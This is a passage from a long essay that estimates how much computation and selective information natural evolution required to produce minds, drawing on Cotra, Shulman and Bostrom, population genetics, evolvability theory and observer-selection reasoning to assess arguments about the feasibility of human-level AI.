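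Both are negligible compared with 10^41 FLOP. Even the weather computer is over a hundred million times slower than Cotra's estimate of 10^25 FLOP/s for worm brains. Ahuja and Schmidt reached the same conclusion using an older weather computer, which gave 4 × 10^29 FLOP. So Sempere's examples would show that the anchor is much too low only if creatures need a much more detailed world than a weather model provides.

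That seems likely, at least for any world that resembles nature. Weather models divide the air into cells kilometres across, which is too coarse to represent a bush that an animal could hide behind. Making the cells ten times narrower in every direction gives 1,000 times as many cells, and the time steps usually have to be ten times shorter too, so the computation increases 10,000-fold.

The older weather machine needed about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate a day, or 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second. If its cells were 10 km wide, raising the computation to Cotra's figure for brains, 10^25 FLOP per simulated second, would shrink them to about 5 metres. Cells 1 cm wide would require 5 × 10^35 FLOP per simulated second, or 5 × 10^51 FLOP over evolutionary history. These figures cover only air. Most of the computation would also go to places where no animal is present, so a better program would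 use fine detail only where creatures could notice it.

We can also estimate the environment's computation per creature. Suppose every human-sized animal needs surroundings as detailed as Minecraft, and there are 10^10 such animals. Simulating their surroundings would take 5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is still negligible compared with the computation in brains. But if each of the 10^21 nematodes needs the same, the requirement rises to 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^48 FLOP in total, which is 50 million times as much computation as the brains need.

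A nematode may need much less than that. But if we count the computation in worms' brains because evolution had to test them, we should also count the computation needed for a world to test them in. Someone who thinks the worms need no proper world should probably leave most of their brains out of the count as well.

In a discussion that Sempere reports, Misha Yagudin said that leaving out the environment's computation would be within the precision of the estimate if it added 10%, a mistake if it were ten times the brains' computation, and a "disaster" if it were 10^10 times. The worms' environments fall between the last two cases.

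### Exact physics

The computation needed to simulate the environment has no sensible upper limit if the simulation must copy nature exactly. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate by a blogger called Meandering Moose, who allowed one FLOP per second for each atom. The estimate takes ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each and multiplies by a million to cover other organisms and their surroundings, which gives 10^44 atoms. Simulating these for 10^16 seconds would take 10^60 FLOP.

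The factor of a million is a guess, and one FLOP per second per atom is far too little. Standard molecular simulations update each atom about once every 10^−15 seconds of simulated time, because atoms vibrate so fast. Even at one operation per update, the total would be 10^75 operations. These simulations already simplify the physics. Describing the exact quantum state of just 300 particles with two possible states each can take 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shulman and Bostrom call the requirements for complete microphysical accuracy "utterly infeasible".

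Shulman and Bostrom reject the idea of giving simulated brains robot bodies to avoid simulating the physical environment. The robots would have to survive and reproduce outdoors in real time, so important steps in evolution might again take millions of years.

Evolving a mind probably doesn't require an exact copy of Earth's environment. A simulated world with different chance events, such as which wolves catch which deer, would work just as well if its organisms faced similar problems. The useful quantity is therefore the computation needed to simulate the least detailed world in which minds would evolve.

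### How coarse the world can be

Shulman and Bostrom expect that an environment designed for evolving intelligence would be more efficient than one that closely imitates nature, because it could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, while nature often rewards fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Some AI programs already work in very abstract worlds, such as mathematics or simple games, which take little computation to run. Cotra also expects environments to need substantially less computation than the agents in them.

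This is a reasonable reply to anyone who insists on simulating a whole planet, but it is speculative. We know that Earth was sufficient because minds evolved here, and we have no such evidence for a world of theorems or board games. A simple world might produce creatures that are excellent at its puzzles but helpless elsewhere. The small artificial worlds described earlier did produce new abilities, but their progress levelled off well short of anything like a mind.

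Sempere suggests estimating the least detailed world in which natural selection could produce intelligence, then calculating how much computation it would take to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first step and gave up. They had to choose how fine the detail should be, how large an area to include and which periods to keep, and none of these choices was obvious.

Limiting the simulation's detail to what humans can perceive would leave out microbes, which had a large influence on human evolution. Simulating a single region would leave out the rest of the planet, which affects that region's climate. A smaller world would also contain fewer habitats and organisms, so useful mutations would appear less often. To skip periods when nothing relevant happened, the programmer would have to know which periods those were. Ahuja and Schmidt also noticed that every such choice moves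 the estimate away from the computation evolution took and towards a guess about how much it might have taken.

Researchers could test how much environmental detail evolution needs by evolving similar populations in increasingly detailed worlds, then moving the creatures into unfamiliar worlds to see how well they cope. If extra detail stopped making a difference while the creatures were still gaining new abilities, that would suggest the coarser world was detailed enough for abilities up to that level. Only a robust, adaptive mind that evolved in a coarse world would be conclusive evidence. Failure to produce one would be much weaker evidence that more detail is needed, because a different world that took the same amount of computation might have worked.

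### What an engineer could save

The totals so far assume that the engineer repeats natural selection with all its waste. Natural selection was never aimed at intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list many ways in which someone who did aim at it could save computation. With two that Cotra suggests, smaller populations and clearer signals of fitness, the main ones are:

- Skip the evolution of metabolism and other cell chemistry, since computers run on electricity.
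- Reward intelligence directly. In nature, a better brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and these disadvantages can outweigh its benefits.
- Make the world less deadly, so that creatures live long enough to benefit from learning.
- Arrange tests in order of difficulty, so that populations don't get stuck on a design that is good but can't be improved by small steps.
- Leave out the endless competition between parasites and immune systems.
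- Stop producing mutations that always kill, and use what one mutation does to predict the effects of similar ones.
- Keep the population no larger than the search requires.
- Measure ability more accurately, so that luck decides fewer contests.
- Test each creature for less than a lifetime.

A smaller population could evolve a mind with far less computation. Suppose a useful mutation occurs once in 10^12 births. A population of 10^21 will produce it about a billion times per generation, though a few copies may be enough. A population of 10^9 will take about 1,000 generations to produce it, which is still only 10^12 births. If the mind requires many such mutations in sequence, the smaller population would need about a billionth of the computation. It would take more generations, though, and many new mutations disappear by chance before they spread, so the real reduction would be somewhat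 smaller.

Shorter tests could also greatly reduce the computation needed. Simulating a human-sized brain for 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s takes 10^24 FLOP, while a one-hour test takes about 4 × 10^18, nearly 300,000 times less. Short tests work for skills that a creature has from the start. They are less helpful if the important ability is learning, because measuring how well a brain learns over ten years may require simulating all ten. Cotra takes this possibility seriously, since evolution selected people partly for abilities that show their value over many years.

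Shulman and Bostrom say that all the savings together could be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", and that they have no good basis for a closer estimate. These savings would reduce the estimate of 3 × 10^44 FLOP, which assumes very simple neurons, to 3 × 10^39, 3 × 10^34 or 3 × 10^19 FLOP. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s could perform the last of these in about eight hours. A machine running at 10^41 FLOP/s, if one could exist, could perform even the unreduced total in less than an hour.

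The savings also overlap. A programmer who has already removed the parasites can't save the same computation again by shrinking the population, so estimating each saving separately and multiplying the results would overstate the total. Most of the savings also require knowledge. To arrange tests in order of difficulty, a programmer has to know what makes a problem harder for a developing mind, and to skip the irrelevant periods of history, they have to know what was relevant. These savings therefore depend on an understanding of intelligence that natural selection worked without. The totals may not limit how much computation AI requires, since engineers need not use evolution.

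The table converts every estimate to a total. Shulman and Bostrom's neuron counts, Erdil's estimate and the two estimates for all life cover a billion years, or 3 × 10^16 seconds. The others use Cotra's 10^16 seconds.

| Estimate | What it counts | What it leaves out | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, as published | 10^25 neurons | Bodies and surroundings | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
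| The same, recalculated from their inputs | 10^25 neurons | Bodies and surroundings | 3 × 10^41 to 4 × 10^51 |
| Cotra | Nervous systems of 10^21 worm-like animals | Bodies, surroundings, DNA and precursors of neurons | 10^41 |
| Landenmark and colleagues, extended over time | Transcription of all DNA at once | Other cell processes and surroundings | 5 × 10^55 nucleotide operations, which is physically impossible |
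| Gorshkov, extended over time | Bits that photosynthesis could pay for | Non-living surroundings | At most 3 × 10^51 bit operations |
| Erdil | Computation that sunlight could pay for, after reductions | The extra cost of simulating physical processes | 10^45 |
| One Minecraft-like world | A single game | Brains and most of nature | 5 × 10^27 |
| Weather supercomputer | A coarse atmosphere | Brains and everything below the atmosphere | 6 × 10^32 |
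| A Minecraft-like world for every nematode | 10^21 games | Brains and finer physical detail | 5 × 10^48 |
| Meandering Moose | 10^44 atoms at one FLOP/s each | Nearly all the work of simulating an atom | 10^60 |

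## How fast selection gathers information and which problems it can solve

Nervous systems may have performed 10^41 operations over the course of evolution, but nearly all of them left no trace in any genome. A worm may sense and steer for its whole life, yet selection depends only on how many offspring it leaves. Biologists have been trying since the 1950s to calculate how much information these offspring counts can add to a genome in each generation. Computer scientists have asked the related question of which problems a search can solve in a reasonable time from outcomes alone.

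### The price of one replacement

Imagine a site in a genome where chance alone decides which of the four DNA letters appears. If selection then ensures that the letter is always A, it has reduced four equally likely possibilities to one, which amounts to two bits of information. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, use a definition that also covers partial control:

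D = the sum of ψ(u) × log₂(ψ(u)/φ(u)) over all outcomes u,

where ψ(u) is the probability of outcome u with selection and φ(u) is its probability without. If selection fixes the letters at n sites, D is 2n bits. If it only raises the chance of an A at one site from 25% to 30%, D is less than a hundredth of a bit.

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1957 how many deaths it takes for selection to replace one gene variant with a better one. Take the simplest case, in which each organism has one copy of the gene. A share p of the population has the better variant, and the rest have an extra chance s of dying young. In each generation, a fraction s(1 − p) of the population dies for lack of the better variant, and p rises by about s·p(1 − p). Dividing the deaths by the rise gives 1/p. Adding up the deaths from the starting share p₀ until everyone has the variant then gives

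total deaths = ln(1/p₀) × the size of the population.

The strength of selection, s, cancels out because strong selection kills more organisms per generation but finishes sooner. If the variant starts in one organism in a million, total deaths come to about 14 times the population. Organisms with two copies of each gene usually need more, and Haldane took 30 times the population as typical. At that figure, a species that can sustain losing 10% of each generation in this way needs 300 generations for one replacement. The calculation assumes that the population stays the same size and that no death counts towards two replacements.

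In 1961, Motoo Kimura used Haldane's result to estimate how fast selection gathers information. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* describes him as one of the first to treat selection as a way to obtain information about the environment. When a variant spreads from an initial share p₀ to the whole population, this provides log₂(1/p₀) bits. The total number of selective deaths in Haldane's calculation is proportional to this quantity, so deaths equal to one whole population provide 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 bits, whatever the value of p₀. Kimura assumed that selective deaths equal about 20% of the population each generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation.

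Robert Worden derived a similar limit for visible traits in 1995, allowing for sexual reproduction. The summary on LessWrong gives the example of parents with 16 children, two of whom survive. Selection has picked one child in eight, which gives log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The limit applies to the whole species, however many families it contains. Worden expected a typical rate of a small fraction of a bit per generation.

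### What sex adds

The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in 1999, using a model in which a genome has G sites, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Every pair of parents has four young, and the fittest half of all the young survive. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes, it gains on the order of √G bits per generation.

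Suppose a genome has G = 10^8 sites, and on average half of them are good. The number of good sites per organism then has a standard deviation of 5,000. The better half of the population averages about 4,000 more good sites than the population as a whole. If organisms reproduced by cloning, selection would soon remove this variation, but sex restores most of it each generation.

Yudkowsky objected that MacKay was counting bits "as in bits on a hard drive", and doubted that killing half a population could add more than one bit to the frequencies of its gene variants. He is right about the first generation. The share of good variants at each site rises only from 50% to 50.004%, which by the definition above is 0.46 bits across all 10^8 sites. But the information grows with the square of the total shift from 50%. After 100 similar generations it reaches thousands of bits, or dozens per generation,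 so one bit per generation can't be a general limit.

Worden has replied that his limit stands because fitness in real organisms is nothing like a simple sum. He is surely right that genes interact, but how much this lowers the rate depends on which genes interact and how strongly, and we can't determine that from either model.

Hledík and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require fitness to be a sum. The information a population gains in one generation is at most

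k × N × C,

where N is the number of organisms, k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction, and C measures how much fitness varies. If half the organisms leave two offspring each and the rest leave none, C is one bit. A population of 10,000 that reproduces sexually could then gain up to 20,000 bits per generation, though most would gain far less.

The older limits were much stricter because they ignored the role of chance in evolution. Suppose a new variant appears in one organism out of 100. If only that organism breeds, the variant takes over at once, and selection gains 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6 units. Weak selection barely improves the variant's chances, but it can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Strong selection gains less per unit because part of its cost goes toward making the takeover faster, and only the final outcome counts as information in the genome.

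### The total for a lineage

To estimate how much information a lineage could have gained since animals diversified about 500 million years ago, Kimura assumed roughly one generation a year. The human line has had 240,000 generations in the six million years since it split from the chimpanzee line, at 25 years per generation.

| Rate per generation | Over 500 million generations | Over 240,000 generations |
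|---|---|---|
| Kimura, 0.29 bits | 1.4 × 10^8 bits (18 megabytes) | 70,000 bits (9 kilobytes) |
| One bit | 5 × 10^8 bits (63 megabytes) | 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) |
| MacKay, about √G bits | Enough to fill the genome many times over | Enough to fill the genome |

Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, put the human genome at about 700 megabytes. At least 7% of it, or 49 megabytes, is under purifying selection, meaning small changes there usually reduce fitness. Kimura's rate gives less than half of those 49 megabytes, while one bit per generation gives slightly more than 49. Kimura's rate is still compatible with the larger figure because animals inherited many of their genes from microbes that had already been evolving for some three billion years, with much shorter generations.

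The last column matters more for minds. If either of the slow rates is right, selection has added no more than 30 kilobytes of information to the human line since it split from the chimpanzee line. The genetic changes that distinguish human minds would then be a small addition to an ape's brain. MacKay's model does not impose this limit.

### Keeping what selection has gained

Mutations keep damaging genomes, so selection has to maintain old information as well as gather new. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to calculate how much a mammal's genome can hold. His argument had three steps:

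1. Mammals undergo roughly one bit of selection per generation.
2. Each harmful mutation eventually causes one death, whether it is severe or mild, because a mild one spreads further before it kills anyone.
3. DNA copying makes about one error per 10^8 bases per generation, so one bit of selection can protect at most about 10^8 bases, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the result, but the simulation did not confirm it. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a population can maintain grows as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and withdrew his calculation, though not the general idea that such limits exist.

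The third step doesn't follow from the second, as explained on LessWrong, because one death can remove many mutations. If organisms carry M harmful mutations each on average, the number varies by about √M from one organism to another. Killing the half of the population with the most mutations lowers the average by roughly 0.8√M. Suppose all three billion bases of the human genome matter, so that each copy adds 30 new mutations. The population stops deteriorating when 0.8√M equals 30, at about 1,400 mutations per organism. The argument assumes that mating is random and that the organisms with the most mutations always die first, so real populations will do worse. In 1968, John Maynard Smith and others had raised the same objection to Haldane's calculation, which also let each death count only once.

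The evidence also contradicts the 25-megabyte figure. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in the comments that it implies that no organism has more functional DNA than that. The functional 7% of the human genome's three billion bases comes to 210 million, about twice the limit.

Yudkowsky's figure describes one case fairly well. Hledík and colleagues find that strong selection on separate sites maintains about 0.69/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate. For μ = 10^−8, this is 7 × 10^7 bits, about a third of Yudkowsky's figure. When selection and mutation are both weak, selection can maintain about N/μ bits per unit of cost, where N is the population size. For 10,000 organisms with the same mutation rate, that would be 10^12 bits, over a hundred times what the genome can store.

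They also simulated 40 organisms with 1,000 freely recombining sites. Selection maintained 88 bits of information and needed only 0.0012 bits per generation to do so. Each site held less than a tenth of a bit, too little to be reliable alone, but together the sites kept the trait far from where it would have been by chance. Linked genes and strong selection on many sites at once both reduced this efficiency.

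### Sites that matter without having been selected

Counting the sites that matter can greatly overstate what selection has contributed. Peck and Waxman illustrate this with the NK model, in which each of N sites makes a contribution to fitness that depends on K other sites. If no sites interact, selection eventually finds the best genotype, changing about 75% of the letters from a random start. If every site interacts with every other, the population reaches a local peak, a genotype that no single mutation can improve, after only about ln(3N − 1) replacements.

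For a bacterium with five million letters, that makes 17 replacements. Selection altered only one letter in 300,000, and the rest are as random as they were at the start. At the peak, any change to any letter reduces fitness, so someone who counted the sites where a change is harmful would wrongly credit selection with ten million bits.

Aaronson had made a similar point with a software example. If a programmer can set only a few bits of a largely random program, the other bits can still come to depend on them and on one another. Almost every bit then has a function, although the programmer chose very few. A large number of working parts is therefore poor evidence that selection did much searching, because the amount of searching required depends on how the parts interact.

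### Improving every gene at once

If the parts don't interact, the search is very short. Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, compare evolution with guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K letters. Someone who has to guess the whole word at once needs about K^L attempts. But if the guesser keeps each correct letter and guesses again only at the others, the number of rounds is about

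ln L / ln(K/(K − 1)),

which is close to K ln L when K is large. Their example has L = 20,000, for the genes in a genome, and K = 40. After r rounds, about 20,000 × (39/40)^r letters are still wrong, and this falls below one after about 390 rounds. Including the smaller terms in their formula gives an average of 414 rounds. There are about 10^32,041 possible words (their paper prints 10^34,040, apparently by mistake).

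The value K = 40 comes from an estimate that a population with a million births a year produces about 250 new mutations in each gene, of which one in 10,000 is an improvement. Each gene therefore has a 1 in 40 chance of an improvement each year, and one round takes a year. If the model were taken literally, all 20,000 genes would be replaced in about four centuries.

At Haldane's figure of 300 generations per replacement, it would take six million generations. The guessing model leaves out the time a new variant takes to spread and the deaths this requires, and Wilf and Ewens acknowledge that many favourable mutations disappear by chance. Like the 100-bit example, the model shows that a large number of possibilities is not an obstacle in itself, but it assumes that every gene can improve independently of the others.

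### When there is no slope to follow

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues ask how long evolution takes to discover a new function. In their basic model, a gene is a sequence of L letters, and any sequence close enough to an ideal one performs the function. All other sequences are equally fit, so the population drifts among them.

Suppose a gene of 1,000 letters works if at least half of them match the ideal. About 10^538 sequences qualify, but that is only one in about 10^64 of all possible sequences, because a random sequence matches at only about a quarter of its positions. Drift won't help either, because it tends to move a population away from the ideal unless more than three quarters of the letters are wrong. When half are wrong, for example, a random mutation spoils a correct letter half the time and repairs a wrong one only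 a sixth of the time.

The expected waiting time therefore grows exponentially with the gene's length unless the target is wide enough to include typical random sequences. Life has had time for at most about 10^14 bacterial generations. Even if 10^30 bacteria had each tried a new random sequence every generation, they would have tried only about 10^44 sequences. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that running many searches in parallel doesn't remove the exponential growth, and they cite results showing that recombination shortens the wait by at most a factor proportional to the gene's length.

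Their solution is for the search to start repeatedly from close to the target. Gene duplication can supply spare copies of a gene that is already only a few mutations away from a new function. If two letters out of 1,000 are wrong, the next two mutations repair both with probability 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or about once in 4.5 million attempts. Most copies mutate away from the target and never reach it, but the genome keeps producing new ones. For a fixed number of wrong letters, the number of attempts needed grows only as a power of the gene's length, L.

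The fixed number of wrong letters has to be small. With five wrong letters instead of two, the next five mutations succeed about once in 2 × 10^15 attempts. So the mechanism makes discovery feasible if evolution has already solved a similar problem, but it doesn't explain how evolution solved the earlier one.

### Which responses can evolve

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a more general way to separate what selection can achieve from what it can't. In his theory of evolvability, an organism is a rule that gives a response to each set of circumstances, and the ideal rule gives the best response to each. An organism's performance is the average agreement between its responses and the ideal ones, weighted by how often each set of circumstances occurs.

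In each generation, the organism produces a limited number of mutants, and a limited number of experiences gives a rough estimate of how well each one performs. If some mutants are clearly better than the parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that performs about as well as the parent replaces it. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process gets close to any rule in the class with high probability, while the number of generations, the population size and the number of experiences each grow at most polynomially with the number of features in the environment.

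One evolvable class consists of rules that require every feature in a hidden set, such as "eat it if it is red, round and soft". Suppose each feature is present half the time, independently of the others. An animal that eats everything is right 12.5% of the time. If it requires redness, it is right 62.5% of the time. Requiring roundness as well raises this to 87.5%, and adding softness makes it 100%. Each added requirement improves accuracy, so selection can build the full rule one feature at a time.

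Under a parity rule, an animal should eat something only if an odd number of features from a hidden set are present. With 100 features there are 2^100 possible sets, and an animal whose set differs from the right one by even a single feature is correct exactly half the time, no better than guessing. Mixed strategies don't help much, because no rule can have a correlation above 1% with more than 10,000 of the 2^100 parity rules. Parity rules are therefore not evolvable in Valiant's sense.

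Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class of response rules is evolvable if and only if it can be learned efficiently through correlational queries alone. In each query, the learner proposes a rule and finds out, to within a small error, how well it correlates with the ideal one. The learner never sees the right answer for a particular case.

A learner that sees individual cases can be far more powerful. A simple program can usually work out a parity rule on 100 features from slightly more than 100 random examples with their right answers, by solving a set of linear equations. Animals with brains see individual cases all the time, such as the berry that made them sick. So selection could produce a brain that learns rules selection could never have built in directly. This helps explain why learning is so useful, but it doesn't show that a good learning rule can itself evolve.

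### Climbs that take too long

Selection can be slow to reach even a local peak, which need not be the highest one, though biologists used to assume it could do so quickly. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) showed that in some NK landscapes where each gene's effect depends on just two others, the number of steps in every uphill path from certain starting points to a peak grows exponentially with the number of genes.

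On a hard landscape, fitness can rise steadily and still take very long to reach a peak, because interactions between genes make the route indirect. An odometer climbs in a similar way. Each wheel advances only when the one beside it has gone all the way round, so an odometer with 100 two-position wheels passes through 2^100 readings, although any reading differs from the highest in at most 100 positions.

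Kaznatcheev's other result covers every kind of evolution, including kinds that sometimes move to lower fitness. Finding a local peak on these landscapes is as hard as any problem in PLS, the class of problems in which a computer can quickly check whether a solution has a better neighbour. Most researchers believe that no fast method solves every problem in PLS. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a local peak on every such landscape.

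Even smooth landscapes can be hard for selection to climb. In *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev considers landscapes with no reciprocal sign epistasis, meaning that no two mutations are harmful separately but beneficial together. Each of these landscapes has a single peak and no valleys to cross. On some of them, a population that takes one beneficial mutation at a time still needs an infeasibly long time to reach the peak.

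Even simple interactions between genes can make hill-climbing slow. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) constructs landscapes on which every uphill path from some starting point is exponentially long, even though the network of interacting genes is almost a simple chain. A programmer could find the highest peak quickly by working along the chain and recording the best choices so far. This is one reason not to assume that problems that are hard for evolution are also hard for engineers.

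These results apply less directly to living things than they may seem to. Each step of an exponentially long climb has to increase fitness, so most steps must increase it by a minute amount. Selection in a population of a million can't reliably favour a variant with an advantage much below one in a million. If every step had at least that advantage, seven million steps would multiply fitness a thousandfold, and fitness couldn't keep growing at that rate for 2^100 steps. A real population would climb until the remaining advantages were too small for selection to favour reliably, and then drift. It might never reach the peak, but it could still evolve a good brain.

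### All possible landscapes

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a proof that, averaged over all possible fitness landscapes, every search method that never tests the same candidate twice performs equally well. This no-free-lunch theorem seems to make selection useless, because it implies that hill-climbing does no better on average than blind guessing or deliberately going downhill.

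Suppose each 100-bit string has a fitness of 0 or 1, and every possible assignment of fitnesses counts equally. After 1,000 tests, each untested string has a fitness of 1 in exactly half of the assignments that match the results. The tests therefore provide no information that any method could use to choose a better untested string.

But almost all of these landscapes are tables of random scores. In our world, fitness depends on physics and chemistry, and similar organisms, such as two wolves with slightly different leg lengths, tend to have similar fitness. We have no reason to give the random tables equal weight, so the theorem has very little bearing on evolution on Earth.

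This doesn't make the simplicity argument work, though, because a structured world can still be hard to search. For example, the needle landscape is highly structured, and parity is a simple rule. To be easy to search, a landscape needs a structure in which small improvements lead towards large ones.

### Which variants arise

The search also depends on which variants mutation produces. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) argue in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* that random mutations produce simple forms far more often than complex ones, before selection acts. A monkey typing at random is far more likely to type a short program that prints a million alternating zeros and ones than to type the digits themselves. If genes work like programs for building bodies, many random genomes will build the bodies with short descriptions.

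In symbols, the probability that a random genome produces the form x is at most about

2^(−a·K(x) − b),

where K(x) is an estimate of the form's description length and the constants a and b depend on how genes produce forms. In clusters of proteins, for example, a symmetrical arrangement needs fewer kinds of bond than an irregular one, so fewer sites have to be right and random mutations find it more often.

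*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* looked for the same effect in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from a few numerical genes, and found that simple figures arose more often there too. Such a bias can outweigh selection. If one form arises once in 1,000 births and a fitter one once in 10^12, a population with a million births per generation will produce the first about 1,000 times per generation and the second about once every million generations. The common form may take over before the fitter one appears. Evidence from real embryos is harder to get, because biologists have much less data on how genes shape bodies than on how genes shape molecules.

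*Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that the best solution to a simple physical problem is often simple. Symmetrical organisms may therefore be common because mutations produce symmetry easily, because symmetry works well, or for both reasons, and we can't tell which from the symmetry alone.

Biasing mutations towards simplicity speeds up a search only if the target is simple. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* confirmed this with small grids of bits, where biased mutations reached targets with short descriptions sooner and those with long descriptions later. The largest grids had 256 bits, so the suggestion that the effect would be much greater in a genome of 700 megabytes is an extrapolation.

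A low description length would give only limited help in evolving a mind. Even if the formula's upper limit were exact, with a = 1 and b = 0, a form with a 20-bit description would arise about once in a million random genomes, but one with a 1,000-bit description would arise about once in 10^301. Simplicity bias may make a brain that repeats one circuit many times easier to evolve than one in which every circuit is different, but it can't replace a series of useful intermediate stages.

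### Brains

Nobody has measured the fitness landscape on which brains evolved, so we can't place it in any of these categories with confidence. We do have some evidence about its slope near the brains that exist today. Many human traits, apparently including brain size, depend on thousands of gene variants with small effects. Selection gathers and maintains information most efficiently under roughly these conditions, and MacKay's model and the guessing game are least unrealistic under them. If larger or better-connected brains were useful to our ancestors, selection could probably have improved brains in those ways fairly quickly.

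We can learn little from this about how new abilities originate. Small changes to an ape's brain can improve fitness even if the route from no brain to a brain, or from calls to language, includes long stretches where small changes bring no benefit. Gene duplication makes it possible to cross short stretches of this kind, and the Avida experiments showed that a complicated function can evolve if simpler ones are useful first. Theorems about other fitness landscapes can't establish whether every major step towards human intelligence had such useful intermediate stages. That requires evidence about animals and their history.

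The small information totals don't rule out extremely improbable steps either. An improbable mutation adds few bits, like the lucky accidents on the Life boards. One that arises once in 10^12 births contributes only 40 bits when it spreads, so thirty kilobytes could include a few such steps among thousands of easy ones.

Learning reduces the amount that genes have to specify. A human brain has at least 10^14 connections, so the genome's six billion bits provide only about one bit for every 17,000 connections. Most of the detail must therefore come from growth and experience. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, argues that learning lets organisms gain information faster than it can enter the genome, although what they learn still can't be more complex than their environment. Selection had to produce genes that grow a learner, which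 requires specifying much less than a finished adult mind would. When Yudkowsky still believed in his 25-megabyte limit, he similarly said that the core learning algorithms must fit within it.

The hardness results are therefore weaker evidence that brains were hard to evolve than their wording suggests. They concern exact peaks, worst cases or functions with no useful intermediate stages, whereas a brain only has to be good enough to help its owner survive. The favourable results are also limited, because each assumes the kind of fitness slope that we would need to find in the history of brains.

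## What our own existence shows about the difficulty

The fact that evolution produced minds at least once doesn't show that they are easy to produce, although several people have taken it as evidence that they can't be very hard. Anyone who asks how hard it was to evolve a mind already has one, and would have one even if the odds against it had been enormous.

### From birds to brains

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and he thought intelligent animals should give us the same confidence about intelligent machines. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

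Shulman and Bostrom fill the gap between these premises in two ways. Their "argument from problem difficulty" runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.
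5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

Their "argument from evolutionary algorithms" keeps premises 1 and 2 but replaces 3 and 4 with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all of natural selection's optimisation on a human timescale. They estimated that the necessary speed was far out of reach, so this version depends on how much of evolution's waste engineers can avoid.

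Premise 3 needs support from outside biology, because it is a claim about engineers. Someone who is confident enough in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, since clever people can solve problems that blind search can't. Shulman gives fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as examples in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*

Both versions need premise 2. So does the simplicity argument, if "cheap" means that a search will find minds without extraordinary luck.

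### A history that every civilisation would see

Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce such brains. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces such brains. Under either hypothesis, intelligent beings would look back and find that evolution had produced their ancestors.

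Our own existence is a biased guide to how hard minds are to evolve, because only places where minds evolved contain anyone to ask the question. This bias is called an observer selection effect. Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence here is evidence that it is fairly easy to evolve. The presence of intelligence does not give us the same evidence, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it.

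### Two ways to count observers

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If you accept both, you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers who would be in your situation if it were true.

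Suppose a billion planets have life, and we initially consider two hypotheses equally likely. If intelligence is easy to evolve, one planet in ten produces a civilisation, for a total of 100 million. If it is hard, one in a million does, for a total of 1,000.

Under SSA, with civilisations as the reference class, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily, because every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet. Under SIA, easy intelligence becomes 100,000 times as likely as hard intelligence, because it produces 100,000 times as many civilisations. We would get the same ratio if Earth had been picked at random from all planets with life, so under SIA our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily, an inference the selection effect seemed to rule out.

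Suppose that clever animals outside the civilisation's own ancestry appear on 90% of civilised planets if intelligence is easy to evolve, and on 9% if it is hard. Earth has such animals, so under both assumptions the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve rise tenfold.

| Evidence so far | Odds of easy to hard, SSA | Odds of easy to hard, SIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Our civilisation exists | 1 to 1 | 100,000 to 1 |
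| Clever animals exist too | 10 to 1 | 1,000,000 to 1 |

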